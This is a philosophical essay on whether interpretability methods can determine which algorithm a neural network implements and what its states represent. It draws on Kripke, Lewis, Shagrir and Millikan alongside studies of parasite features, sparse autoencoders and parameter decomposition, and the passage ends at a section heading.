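Finally, one could ask for an independent account of what the network's states represent. If we already knew which states stand for "the person named first acts", we could run the test without searching for that part of the map. Geiger and colleagues explain that such an account is hard to find because, on many philosophical views, what a state represents depends on its causes and effects within the system, and we need an algorithm to divide the system into states with the relevant causes and effects. If we put few limits on the maps, we then get too many claims about representation as well as too many algorithms. To avoid this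 circularity, an account of what states represent would have to draw on something else, such as the network's training or use.

### Spurious pathways under linear maps

Even when the maps are restricted to linear ones, they can make a model appear to follow a rule it doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with an imaginary language model that uses English verbs correctly. The model is given an extra unit that is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and 1 when it is feminine, but no later layer reads this unit. A direction elsewhere in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two so that the model seems to choose "is" or "are" according to the subject's gender.

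The mathematics is short. With an invertible linear map, swapping a single coordinate changes the base activations to

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(r \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\, w$$

where $r$ is the direction along which the map reads the coordinate and $w$ the direction along which it writes it. The only constraint is that $r \cdot w = 1$. In a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same direction, but in other linear maps they can differ.

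Suppose, for example, that the layer has two activations, one for gender and one for the verb, and that the verb is plural when the second is positive. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −3) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −3), so the model continues both with "is". Let $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 3)$. If the man's sentence is the base and the woman's the source, the difference along $r$ is 2, and the swap gives

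$$(-1, -3) + 2 \times (1, 3) = (1, 3)$$

The verb becomes "are", but a swap between two masculine subjects changes nothing. The swaps therefore suggest that gender controls the verb, although no later layer gets information about gender from the unit.

No rotation could do this with these numbers, because it would raise the second activation by at most 1, from −3 to −2. If the genders were at −5 and 5, a rotation could raise it by 5, and the verb would change. Sutter, Yao and colleagues similarly prove that an invertible linear map can join any direction that separates the inputs to any direction that steers the output, if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the variation within each. Rotations can do this too, but only under stricter conditions. The researchers call the result a *parasite feature*.

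They found such features in real models with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activations and then applies a further linear map to just two of the coordinates. In Pythia-1B, this was enough to make the subject's gender influence the verb. They then used the map to look for the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, which rotations had failed to find in the MIB tests. Giving 27 + 64 the "carry" from 18 + 11, which is zero, could lower the answer from 91 to 81, as the schoolbook method predicts.

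Two further experiments count against reading this as the discovery of a carry that earlier searches had missed. When the researchers removed the two directions that the map had found, the model still got 98.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. Removing two random directions made about as little difference. Other parts of the model might have compensated for the loss, so this doesn't prove that the model never uses those directions. The second experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers trained maps to make the supposed carry change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9, and every map succeeded at least 96.6 per cent of the time. No method of addition has a carry that raises the answer by 3. Since the search can find one anyway, finding a carry that raises the answer by 10 is weak evidence that the model has one.

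Testing on new words does not exclude parasite features either. Llama classifies sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" as positive or negative. The researchers trained a map to make this classification depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment, then tested it on nouns and adjectives absent from the training data. On average, the swaps made the intended classification 37 times more probable relative to its opposite.

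These results show that an algorithm can pass the test under a linear map without being the network's own. The linear test is still useful for ruling algorithms out, whereas the earlier theorem showed that the test is trivial with unrestricted maps. A parasite feature requires one direction that separates the inputs in the right way and another that steers the output in the right way, and a network need not have such a pair for every algorithm. But we can't assume that rotations are safe in practice, since in GPT-2 Medium they made gender steer the verb about as well as the more flexible maps did. Even when we find a parasite, the model may still encode the real variable non-linearly.

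The position of ordinary inputs can also reveal parasites. When the researchers aligned Pythia with the genuine rule that plural subjects take plural verbs, sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region where the output is plural, and sentences with singular subjects lay in the region where it is singular. When they aligned it with the false rule about gender, sentences of both kinds lay in the region where the output stays the same, and the direction that separated them was perpendicular to the direction that changed the verb.

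### No fact, or a test that cannot tell

The theorem about unrestricted maps supports the claim that a perfect score under such a map is no evidence for one algorithm for a task over another. Concluding that no fact settles which algorithm the network uses would require the further premise that using an algorithm means only that the algorithm fits the network under some map. Even with that premise, it would be determinate, though trivial, that the network uses every algorithm that satisfies the theorem's assumptions, just as it would be trivial that Putnam's rock runs every automaton.

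The premise is also hard to believe, because networks differ in relevant ways that the score doesn't capture. Llama adds almost as well without the directions that supposedly represent the carry, whereas deleting any one of the five frequencies sharply increased the loss of the network that adds modulo 113. A map with one or two layers is enough for a trained Pythia model but not for an untrained one. These differences exist even if they aren't enough to single out one algorithm.

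In the XOR example, every state of the hidden layer leads to a definite output, and both maps fit all of these facts. They differ only in which states they label (4, 1) and so on, so no further swap could show that one of them is wrong. Chalmers could answer Putnam without claiming that some ways of grouping physical states are more natural than others. But anyone who holds that only one of these two maps is right needs such a claim, or some other reason that doesn't come from the swaps.

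## Whether simplicity or natural features select one rule

Simplicity is an obvious reason to prefer one map or rule to another, but Kripke rejected it as an answer to his sceptic. Scientists often choose the simplest hypothesis that fits their data, and addition seems simpler than quus, which needs a special clause for large numbers. Kripke argued that simplicity can help someone choose between two hypotheses but doesn't determine what fact they are about. The sceptic already allows the adder to know all the facts, so she wouldn't need simplicity to choose.

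A detective may reasonably prefer a theory with one burglar to one with five, because some definite number of people broke into the house. But if a novelist describes a burglary without deciding how many burglars there were, one is not the true number just because it is simpler.

Kripke and Wright also objected that speakers know what they mean without inferring it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone adding can tell that "125" fits what she meant by "plus" without looking for the simplest explanation of her past answers. This objection matters less for networks, because a network can follow a rule without knowing which rule it is.

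Kripke's main argument concerns simplicity as evidence of which rule someone follows. It does not rule out the view that simplicity, or something like it, is part of what makes a rule the one someone follows. David Lewis defended such a view in 1983.

### Lewis on natural properties

Lewis accepted the naive answer to the sceptic, that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while "quadding" means starting to do something different. But a person who quadds could also claim to be going on in the same way, so Lewis needed an account of sameness that doesn't depend on who is describing it. He took it from his theory of properties, which holds that some properties are more *natural* than others, in the sense that the things that have them really are alike. Unit electric charge is perfectly natural. Green is more natural than *grue*, the philosophers' invented property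 of being green before a certain date and blue after it.

His answer has four premises:

1. Everything the adder has said or is disposed to say fits several functions.
2. Some functions are more natural than others, whatever anyone thinks about them.
3. What a person means is the most natural candidate that fits her use of the word.
4. Addition is more natural than quus.

Lewis allowed that addition is not perfectly natural, but said that "quadding is worse by a disjunction", because its definition joins two cases with an "or". The third premise is his reply to Kripke. If it is true, naturalness is part of what makes it a fact that she means one thing rather than another, not just evidence for that fact.

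One can object that naturalness needs a ground of its own. Consider a quus-like function that gives a sum one too high for large numbers:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ x + y + 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This definition has a disjunction in it. But someone who started with ⊕ could define addition in the same way:

$$x + y = \begin{cases} x \oplus y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ (x \oplus y) - 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

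For her, addition is the function with the extra clause. Lewis therefore can't rely on the form of the definitions, and has to hold that addition is objectively more natural. He has a case for objective naturalness in physical properties, because he already needs it to explain what laws of nature are. It is less clear that the case extends to arithmetic. The encyclopedia quotes Boghossian, who sees no obvious notion of naturalness that would cover both the properties in laws of nature and mathematical functions.

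James Shaw has recently defended a version without Lewis's metaphysics. He holds that the adder means addition because addition is the most regular and uniform continuation of the applications she clearly got right, in the everyday sense of "regular" and "uniform". This is easier to accept, but applied to a network, it would rely on our everyday sense of those words.

If Lewis is right, his principle helps with the network that has room only for sums of numbers of up to 22 digits. Addition and a quus that departs from it at 23 digits both fit everything this network can do, and addition is more natural. But the principle doesn't select addition for the network that goes wrong at 21 digits. The function $f$, which has the mistakes built in, fits all of this network's outputs, and addition does not. To count the wrong answers as mistakes, a follower of Lewis has to let naturalness make up for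 a poor fit and say how much naturalness is needed to offset a given amount of misfit.

### The shortest joint description

*Description length* offers a way to put fit and simplicity on one scale. The *minimum description length* principle recommends the shortest description of the data, measured in bits. Applied to a network, it would select the algorithm $A$ and alignment map $\tau$ that together minimise

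$$L(A) + L(\tau) + L(\text{errors})$$

where $L(A)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the algorithm, $L(\tau)$ the number needed for the map, and $L(\text{errors})$ the number needed to list the cases in which the two together make a wrong prediction about the network. This gives an answer in the case where one algorithm fits with 97 per cent accuracy under a one-layer map and another fits perfectly under a four-layer map. The first wins if listing its errors takes fewer bits than the extra layers and any difference between the algorithms.

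Including the map when measuring simplicity prevents people from hiding computation in it. The proof that every algorithm fits uses maps that may have to list the network's states one by one. For hierarchical equality with four digits, such a list has 10,000 entries, whereas a rotation of two coordinates takes a single angle. But for XOR, the list has only four ordinary states, so counting its length does little to exclude the map.

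A more general difficulty is that the length of a description depends on the language. Let $K_U(x)$ be the length of the shortest program in language $U$ that produces $x$. A standard theorem states that for any two general-purpose programming languages $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

for every $x$. The reason is that one can write a translator in $U$ for programs in $V$. Putting the translator in front of the shortest program in $V$ gives a program in $U$ that produces the same result, and the translator has the same length whatever $x$ is. The same works in the other direction, and $c$ is the length of the longer translator.

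When the difference between two descriptions is large, the constant hardly matters. Early in its training, the network that adds modulo 113 had learned 3,830 pairs and got most of the other 8,939 wrong. If its answers to those 8,939 pairs followed no pattern, listing them would take about 61,000 bits. The network's function would then be simpler than addition only in a language with those answers built in, and a translator between that language and an ordinary programming language would have to be about as long as the list.

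The whole description of a small circuit, by contrast, may be shorter than a translator. The two algorithms for XOR that both passed the swap test are an example. The number of operations each needs depends on which operations count as basic:

| Basic operations | A or B, but not both | A without B, or B without A |
|---|---|---|
| "and", "or", "not" | 4 | 5 |
| "or", "without" | 4 | 3 |
| a weighted sum with a threshold | 3 | 3 |

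In the second row, "A and B" has to be written as "A without (A without B)", so the first algorithm takes four steps. Translating between the first two vocabularies takes only a line or two, but the algorithms differ by only one or two operations, so that is enough to change which one is shorter. The same is true of plus and quus, whose definitions differ by one clause.

A follower of Lewis would say that the right language is the one whose basic words stand for natural things. For a network, the best candidate seems to be the operations it performs, which are weighted sums followed by a non-linear step. The two algorithms tie in that language (last row of the table). Counting the size of the weights or the number of connections could break the tie, but each is a further choice about what to count.

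### Simplicity as a cause

Simplicity also matters to the argument because training tends to produce simple solutions. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report a 2024 finding by Branton DeMoss and others that, during grokking, a network's complexity rises while it memorises its examples and falls just as it begins to generalise. Weight decay is plausibly part of the cause.

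A bias toward simplicity explains how a network came to have one mechanism rather than another, but it does not make the mechanism what it is. A river usually follows the easiest way downhill, but its course is wherever the water runs, even if engineers have forced it onto a harder route. Suppose that training goes badly and the network learns a roundabout method of adding. That method is still the network's own if simplicity is only a cause. If simplicity also helped to determine which rule a network uses, a shorter algorithm that passed the same tests might count as its rule, even though training never produced it.

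The kind of simplicity that matters in training may also differ from the simplicity of a written description. "Add the numbers and take the remainder on division by 113" is much shorter than an account of cosines and sines on five circles. A researcher who looked only for the shortest algorithm with the right outputs would have chosen the short version and missed the circles, which the network demonstrably depends on. The method improves if it also counts the complexity of the map between the algorithm and the network's states, because the short version would need a complicated map. But the choice of algorithm then depends mostly on the map's complexity, which depends on how one describes those states. Pythia models needed a less complex map as they trained, but this is likewise an effect of training and doesn't by itself give simplicity any other role.

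### Looking for a network's natural parts

The dependence on language would be less troubling if a network had natural parts of its own. Researchers could then describe every algorithm in terms of those parts, and the shortest description would be the shortest in the network's own vocabulary. The most popular tool for finding such parts is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It turns a list of activations $h$ into a much longer list $f$ and then tries to rebuild $h$ from it:

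$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The non-linear step $\sigma$ removes negative values, so that many entries of $f$ are zero. Each entry is called a *latent*, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the larger network's activations. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda S(f)$$

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activations $\hat{h}$ are from the originals. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, that grows with the activity of the latents. The autoencoder therefore has to describe each state with a few directions from a large *dictionary*. People can often recognise what makes a latent active, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge.

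If the larger network has natural parts and this method finds them, repeating the method should give the same parts. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the *seed*, the number that determines the random starting weights. They then matched latents one to one across each pair to maximize total similarity. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared the directions it reads or the directions it writes, and if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both comparisons. A cosine similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, which is close in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where two random directions are usually almost perpendicular.

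Autoencoders with about 33,000 latents, trained on one layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, shared only 42 per cent of their latents. Those with 131,000 latents, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders on Pythia, on average about 35 per cent of each one's latents had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unshared latents had clear interpretations, so one can't dismiss all of them as noise.

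Agreement also depends on the method. It fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. *TopK* autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest latents, agreed less than the older type with a penalty on activity. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with the older type and smaller dictionaries found that more than 90 per cent of the latents were shared.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up the activations and not a list of what the model "truly" uses. The first claim seems right, but the second doesn't follow from the disagreement between seeds alone. They explain that training can stop at many different solutions, each better than all its close neighbours. Two runs might therefore miss a single best solution in different ways, so the parts could be determinate even though a single run doesn't identify them.

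### Shared regions and arbitrary axes

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at which features fail to recur across runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and for each latent counted how many of the other runs contained a similar direction. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 per cent of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose found, although the model, the layer and the matching rule also differ. Most latents had a match either in nearly every other run or in hardly any.

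The latents that kept returning also contributed most to the autoencoder's reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of them and measured how much worse the autoencoder rebuilt the activations and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token. Removing four times as many unstable latents did much less damage, even though the larger number roughly made up for their being active less often. The unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation, and the stable ones more often to phrases and broader groups of meanings.

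The unstable latents changed individually from run to run, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space. That region was large, with an effective dimension about 60 per cent that of the whole space. But a classifier trained to pick out the unstable latents in one run did almost as well in another, which would be surprising if the region varied much.

Features can be determinate even when a method identifies only the region they lie in, so finding only the region does not show that the axes within it are arbitrary. In an artificial test, Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from known features confined to a region with few dimensions. The autoencoders found the region but did not line up with the individual features. Nobody knows whether GPT-2 has any such features.

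Agreement between runs does not prove that a part is natural, because all the runs rely on the same assumptions. A 2025 study by Thomas Heap and others found that autoencoders trained on Pythia transformers with random weights also yield features with plausible interpretations. Some apparent parts may therefore come from the text and the method.

### Features that split and merge

The size of the dictionary is also a choice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any size yields *canonical* units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on a layer of GPT-2 and moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. A latent that made the smaller autoencoder rebuild the activations better had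 added information, while one that made it do worse mostly repeated what was already there.

Both things happened. The autoencoder with 1,536 latents has one for the phrase "make sure" that resembles no latent in the autoencoder with 768. By Leask and colleagues' measure of similarity, 657 of the larger autoencoder's latents were new in this way. This shows that small dictionaries are incomplete. The network could still have natural parts, since a larger dictionary might contain more of them.

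Splitting and merging are harder to reconcile with natural parts. An earlier study found that a feature for base64 text split into three in a larger dictionary, including one for letters and one for digits. Leask and colleagues also found latents that seemed to combine several from a smaller dictionary. They explain this with an imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents has one for each colour and each shape, so it needs two to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine can have one for each combination, so it needs only one. Since the penalty favours fewer active latents, the larger autoencoder will learn a latent for "blue square" even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

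Leask and colleagues tested whether real latents are combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions that a first one had learned. It described 49,152 latents with a dictionary of 2,304 parts, using about four for each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model that was given a latent's parts chose the correct description from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. However, the second autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so the parts did not fully account for latents such as the one for Einstein.

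Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. They studied only two models and no very large dictionaries, and they leave open whether canonical units exist. In the imaginary case, we can also settle the matter by looking at what later layers do with the activations. If changing the colour has the same effect on those layers regardless of shape, the six separate features describe how the network uses the information, whatever the penalty favours. This is Davies's test for a common cause again, and it relies more on interventions than on simplicity.

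### Decomposing the weights

A newer approach looks for parts in the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, start from the minimum description length principle and divide all of a network's weights $\theta$ into components:

$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$$

They require the components to add up to the real weights and to be individually simple, with as few as possible used on any one input. They point out that a list of all the neurons would be accurate but needlessly long. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, they expect one component to contain it, perhaps spread over several layers. Removing this component should make no difference on inputs where the network doesn't use the fact.

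In the simplest case, a component of a single weight matrix has the form $uv^{\top}$. For an input $x$, it measures how far $x$ points along $v$ and adds that amount of $u$ to the output. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes such a component as reading one direction and writing another, and adds a measure of when the component takes part.

Different sets of components can add up to the same weights. Suppose a layer copies two activations unchanged. One can divide it into a component that copies the first activation and another that copies the second. One can also divide it into two components that copy the amounts along the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). On the input (1, 0), these produce (0.64, 0.48) and (0.36, −0.48), which add up to (1, 0).

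Which of the two divisions uses fewer components depends on the inputs. If ordinary inputs always have one activation at zero, the first division needs one component at a time and the second needs two. If ordinary inputs lie along the slanted directions instead, the first needs two and the second needs one. The weights are the same in both cases, so what makes one division natural must include facts about the inputs. A network's parts could therefore change when people start using it on different text, though this isn't an objection to the method.

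Braun and colleagues developed a method that recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models with only a small error. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) called that method impractical because it required too much computation and was sensitive to its settings, and they proposed a version that works on slightly larger models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divided the 24 weight matrices in a language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 components, of which about 10,000 were in use. Recovering a mechanism in a toy model is good evidence that the method can find parts where they exist, but weaker evidence that a language model has one correct division, because the researchers still choose how to measure simplicity and how to weigh it against the other requirements.

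### Whether networks contain explanations

Some researchers think all this work has a single target. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that trained networks contain explanations of their own behaviour, which people can extract. They call the ideal one the *ur-explanation*. It describes how a network computes its outputs in terms of the structure it learned, where structure is whatever makes a system compressible. They call an explanation *faithful* if the states it predicts closely match the network's real activations at every layer.

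This standard is stricter than one based only on outputs, and it would rule out both short algorithms in the invented XOR network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also claim that the ur-explanation is unique. They base this on the *no-miracles argument* for scientific realism, the argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its best theories were not at least roughly true. Networks predict new cases very well, so it would be a miracle if their internal states did not correspond to real structure in the world. Likewise, if a researcher's explanation predicts a network's activations layer by layer, it would be a miracle if it did not roughly match the ur-explanation.

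The no-miracles argument gives some support to the claim that there is structure to find, but not to the claim that only one description of it is correct, because several descriptions can succeed by capturing the same structure in different terms. Sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds are probably an example. Where they disagree about individual features but cover the same region of activation space, the success of one is no reason to think that the network itself uses that autoencoder's feature directions.

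A perfect match at every layer doesn't select the ur-explanation either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a complete record of a network's calculation on an input is always available and always correct, but they don't count it as a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Conciseness must therefore be part of what selects the ur-explanation, and how concise an explanation is depends on the vocabulary used to state it. They accept something similar about the explanations people give, which they say always reflect the interpreter's concepts and purposes. Their example is the sparse autoencoder, whose users assume that features are directions and that few are active at once. They could still hold that the ur-explanation doesn't depend on anyone's concepts, but then they would need a measure of compression that doesn't either.

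The account of the network that adds modulo 113 has been cited as a faithful explanation, and it is probably the best example available. But if later work is right about how such networks combine the two numbers, an explanation can be correct about almost every layer and still get an important step wrong.

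## What fixes what the states stand for and what counts as a mistake

As the slide rule showed, settling a network's outputs and steps doesn't settle what its states stand for. An electronic gate is an even simpler example. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, describe one with two inputs and an output, each either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts). The output is high only when both inputs are high. This makes it an "and" gate if high stands for 1, and an "or" gate if high stands for 0:

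| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Two functions are *duals* if swapping 0 and 1 turns each into the other. "Not" is its own dual, so a gate that turns high into low and low into high computes "not" whether high stands for 1 or 0. Any circuit built only from such gates also computes the same function on either reading. This settles which function the circuit computes, but not which voltage stands for 1.

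Fresco and colleagues don't regard this indeterminacy as a problem, and they speculate that a brain might exploit it by using one structure for several tasks.

The same thing can happen with numbers. Take a network that adds modulo 6, with six patterns of activation, A to F, for the numbers 0 to 5. Now read the pattern for each number $k$ as standing for $3^k$ modulo 7 instead:

| Pattern | A | B | C | D | E | F |
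|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Second reading | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Given C and F, the network produces B. On the first reading this is 2 + 5 = 1, which is correct modulo 6. On the second it is 2 × 5 = 3, which is correct modulo 7. The translation works for every pair because

$$3^a \times 3^b = 3^{a+b}$$

and the powers of 3 modulo 7 repeat after six steps. C, E and F stand for the same numbers on both readings, but even those patterns don't tell us which operation the network performs. Given C and E, it produces A, so it either adds 2 and 4 to get 0 or multiplies them to get 1.

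There are 720 ways to assign the numbers 0 to 5 to the six patterns, and only two of them make the network add modulo 6. These are the usual assignment and the one that gives each pattern the negative of its usual number. So anyone who knows that the network adds modulo 6 can narrow down what its states stand for to two possibilities. But knowing that it adds rather than multiplies requires knowing something about what the states stand for.

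### One device, two computations

In these examples we know which physical states count as the same, and only their interpretation is open. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, argues from a case where it is also open which states count as the same. The inputs and output of his gate can each be low, medium or high. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If only high counts as 1, the gate computes "and". If medium also counts as 1, it computes "or". High stands for 1 both times, unlike in the first example.

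Shagrir pairs this gate with another, whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. When both inputs are high, the first gate gives high and the second gives medium. If only high counts as 1, the result is 10, the binary numeral for 2, and the machine has added 1 and 1. If medium also counts as 1, the result is 11, and the machine is two "or" gates.

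His argument runs as follows:

1. One physical device can implement several algorithms at once.
2. Which of them counts as its computation can depend on the task it is performing.
3. Something must therefore select the one that counts.
4. The device's internal physical properties can't select it, because they are the same whichever task it performs. What its states stand for can.

What the device computes depends partly on what its states stand for. If low and medium both stand for apples and high stands for oranges, low and medium are grouped together and the gate computes "and". If low stands for apples and medium and high both stand for oranges, it computes "or". Not every change in what the states stand for matters, because replacing apples and oranges with green and red would leave the grouping, and so the computation, the same.

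Shagrir's earlier version of the argument, in *Content, Computation and Externalism*, uses an example from Martin Davies. Part of a visual system works out depth from the difference between the images in two eyes. In some remote creature, a physically identical part of the auditory system works out a property of sounds. Shagrir thinks scientists would say the two parts compute different things if the two tasks depend on different groupings of the same states.

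Some philosophers reply that the gate's real computation is the full table with three levels, and that "and" and "or" are only ways of using it. Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo defend versions of this view. Shagrir objects that an adding machine with a third level would then never be computationally equivalent to one without it, even if both added in the same way. This consequence counts against the view, but its defenders can accept it and say that the two machines have something else in common. Much of the disagreement seems to be about how to use the word "computation", since everyone accepts the table.

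### Looking at the surroundings

Gualtiero Piccinini agrees that something outside the device selects the computation, but denies that it has to be content. He thinks it is enough to look at what the device is connected to, such as a keyboard and a display, or sense organs and muscles. Suppose the gate controls a robotic arm that moves only when the output is high. Low and medium outputs then have the same effect, so the gate computes "and", and nobody has to say what any state stands for.

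Shagrir replies with the example of an arm that moves a long way when the output is high, a little when it is medium, and not at all when it is low. Whether the gate computes "and" or "or" now depends on whether a small movement counts as a movement. Including the arm's effects on its surroundings may not settle this. Even if only large movements seem to reach apples, small movements might turn out to reach small apples. Shagrir argues that nobody has yet produced a wider account that avoids the problem without bringing in content, though he doesn't claim that no such account could work.

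Shagrir also describes a case where content and surroundings pick out different computations. Medium and high outputs stand for oranges, but the arm moves only when the output is high. We need "or" to explain how the device sorts fruit, but "and" to explain when the arm moves. Shagrir concludes that content has priority when we want to explain the sorting. But by the same reasoning, the arm has priority when we want to explain its movement. The example is better support for the premise that the relevant computation varies with the question than for a general priority of content.

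Others keep content out of computation. *Miscomputing Individualistically* defends the view that, given the laws of nature, a system's physical structure alone determines its computational structure, though it allows the environment to affect what thoughts are about. Frances Egan treats content as a "gloss" on a computational theory. Oron Shagrir objects in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that specific content determines which mathematical function a system computes. Egan summarizes the objection in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, saying that this would make the computational description partly a gloss as well.

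For a language model, the surroundings include people who read "68" as the number 68 and "+" as a plus sign. Their reading fixes the content of the model's inputs and outputs, but nobody reads its internal states this way. In the transformer that multiplies modulo 113 by adding exponents round a circle, for example, the point on the circle for a number could stand for that number or for its exponent. Each exponent belongs to exactly one number, so the state carries information about both, and changing one changes the other. Reading the point as an exponent makes the steps easier to follow, while reading it as a number makes the connection to the input clearer. As with alignment maps, appealing to content doesn't help until we have an independent account of content.

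### A network that learns the wrong sums

A state that has content can misrepresent. Shagrir gives the example of a mental state that stands for cows but sometimes occurs when its owner sees a horse in poor light. We want to say that the state misrepresents the horse as a cow, but one could also say that it stands for cows or badly lit horses, in which case there is no mistake. This is the error problem again, because what the system does fits both descriptions, and so the standard for error has to come from elsewhere.

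An invented network shows how much depends on the source of that standard. It adds whole numbers from 0 to 99, and it learned from 3,000 of the 10,000 possible pairs. About 5 per cent of the answers in its training set are wrong in a systematic way. Whenever the first number ends in 8 and the second is odd, the answer is one too low:

$$q(x, y) = \begin{cases} x + y - 1 & \text{if } x \text{ ends in 8 and } y \text{ is odd} \\ x + y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

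The network learns this pattern and extends it to unseen pairs. It outputs 124 for 68 + 57. It also outputs 96 for 40 + 55, where both addition and $q$ give 95. On every other pair, its outputs match $q$.

Simple dispositionalism would count neither 124 nor 96 as a mistake. Most people would want to call 96 a mistake, but 124 is harder to classify.

### Training as selection

Ruth Millikan answered Kripke in 1990 by appealing to evolution. Her example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one place and darts off to intercept passing females. To catch one, it has to turn through an angle that depends on how fast her image moves across its eye. The fly doesn't represent this rule, but its ancestors bred because they conformed to it often enough. Conforming to the rule is therefore a biological function of the fly's nervous system, and a fly that turns through the wrong angle has failed to perform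 that function, even if most flies fail most of the time.

This gives Millikan a reply to Buechner's objection that a rival program always has the same survival value. A rule with an exception for some speed that no ancestor encountered fits the ancestors' history equally well. But the exception doesn't help explain why they bred, so that rule isn't the one selection favoured.

This idea applies to networks, though not perfectly. Training repeatedly changes a single set of weights to reduce the error, rather than breeding a population of networks and keeping the best ones. It is closer to Fred Dretske's account, which gives learning the role that Millikan gives evolution. On either account, the weights are as they are because of what earlier versions of them did, and one can say that a mechanism in the network has the function of doing whatever made training keep it.

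On this view, the invented network has the function of computing $q$. Answering 124 reduced the error whenever a pair of this kind came up in training, which is why the network's weights subtract 1 in such cases. So 124 is correct, and 125 would have been a mistake. The answer 96 is also a mistake, because nothing in training favoured it.

What counts as a mistake depends on which weights training kept, as well as on which answers were in the training set. Suppose the wrong answers had been scattered at random, and the network had learned to add without reproducing them. Training would have kept the adding mechanism because it gave the right sums for the other 95 per cent. The mechanism's function would then be to add, and 125 would be correct even where the training set had 124.

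There are three difficulties with this account.

One difficulty concerns pairs outside the training set. The network answers 58 for 38 + 21, a pair it never saw, as $q$ requires. Millikan would say that an exception for this pair explains nothing about why training kept the weights. That is true, but the answer 58 doesn't explain it either, since the pair never came up in training. Her defender can reply that if the weights that subtract 1 from the sums of familiar pairs also do so here, the answer comes from a mechanism that training kept for doing that. Researchers could test this with interventions. But the reply doesn't help with the network that adds numbers of up to 20 digits and goes wrong at 21. Its answers also come from a mechanism that training kept, and saying that the mechanism's function was to add numbers of any length goes beyond anything that reduced the error.

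Selection can also happen more than once. Suppose the engineer trained ten networks, tested them on correct sums, and kept the one with the best score. The training program favoured 124, but the engineer then selected for correct addition. Someone who relies on selection has to say which process determines the network's function, or accept that the network has two conflicting functions.

The most serious limit concerns what the states stand for. Suppose one engineer wants a network to add modulo 6 and another wants one to multiply modulo 7. Each writes her training examples using the letters A to F, following her own line of the table of patterns. The two training sets are then identical, and if the networks start from the same random weights, training changes both in the same way. Selection can make it a mistake to answer D when given C and F, but nothing in the training makes B stand for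 1 rather than 3. Evolution may do more to fix what states stand for, because a hoverfly's ancestors had to catch real hoverflies. A network trained on robot movements would be more like the fly than one trained on letters.

### What the designers wanted

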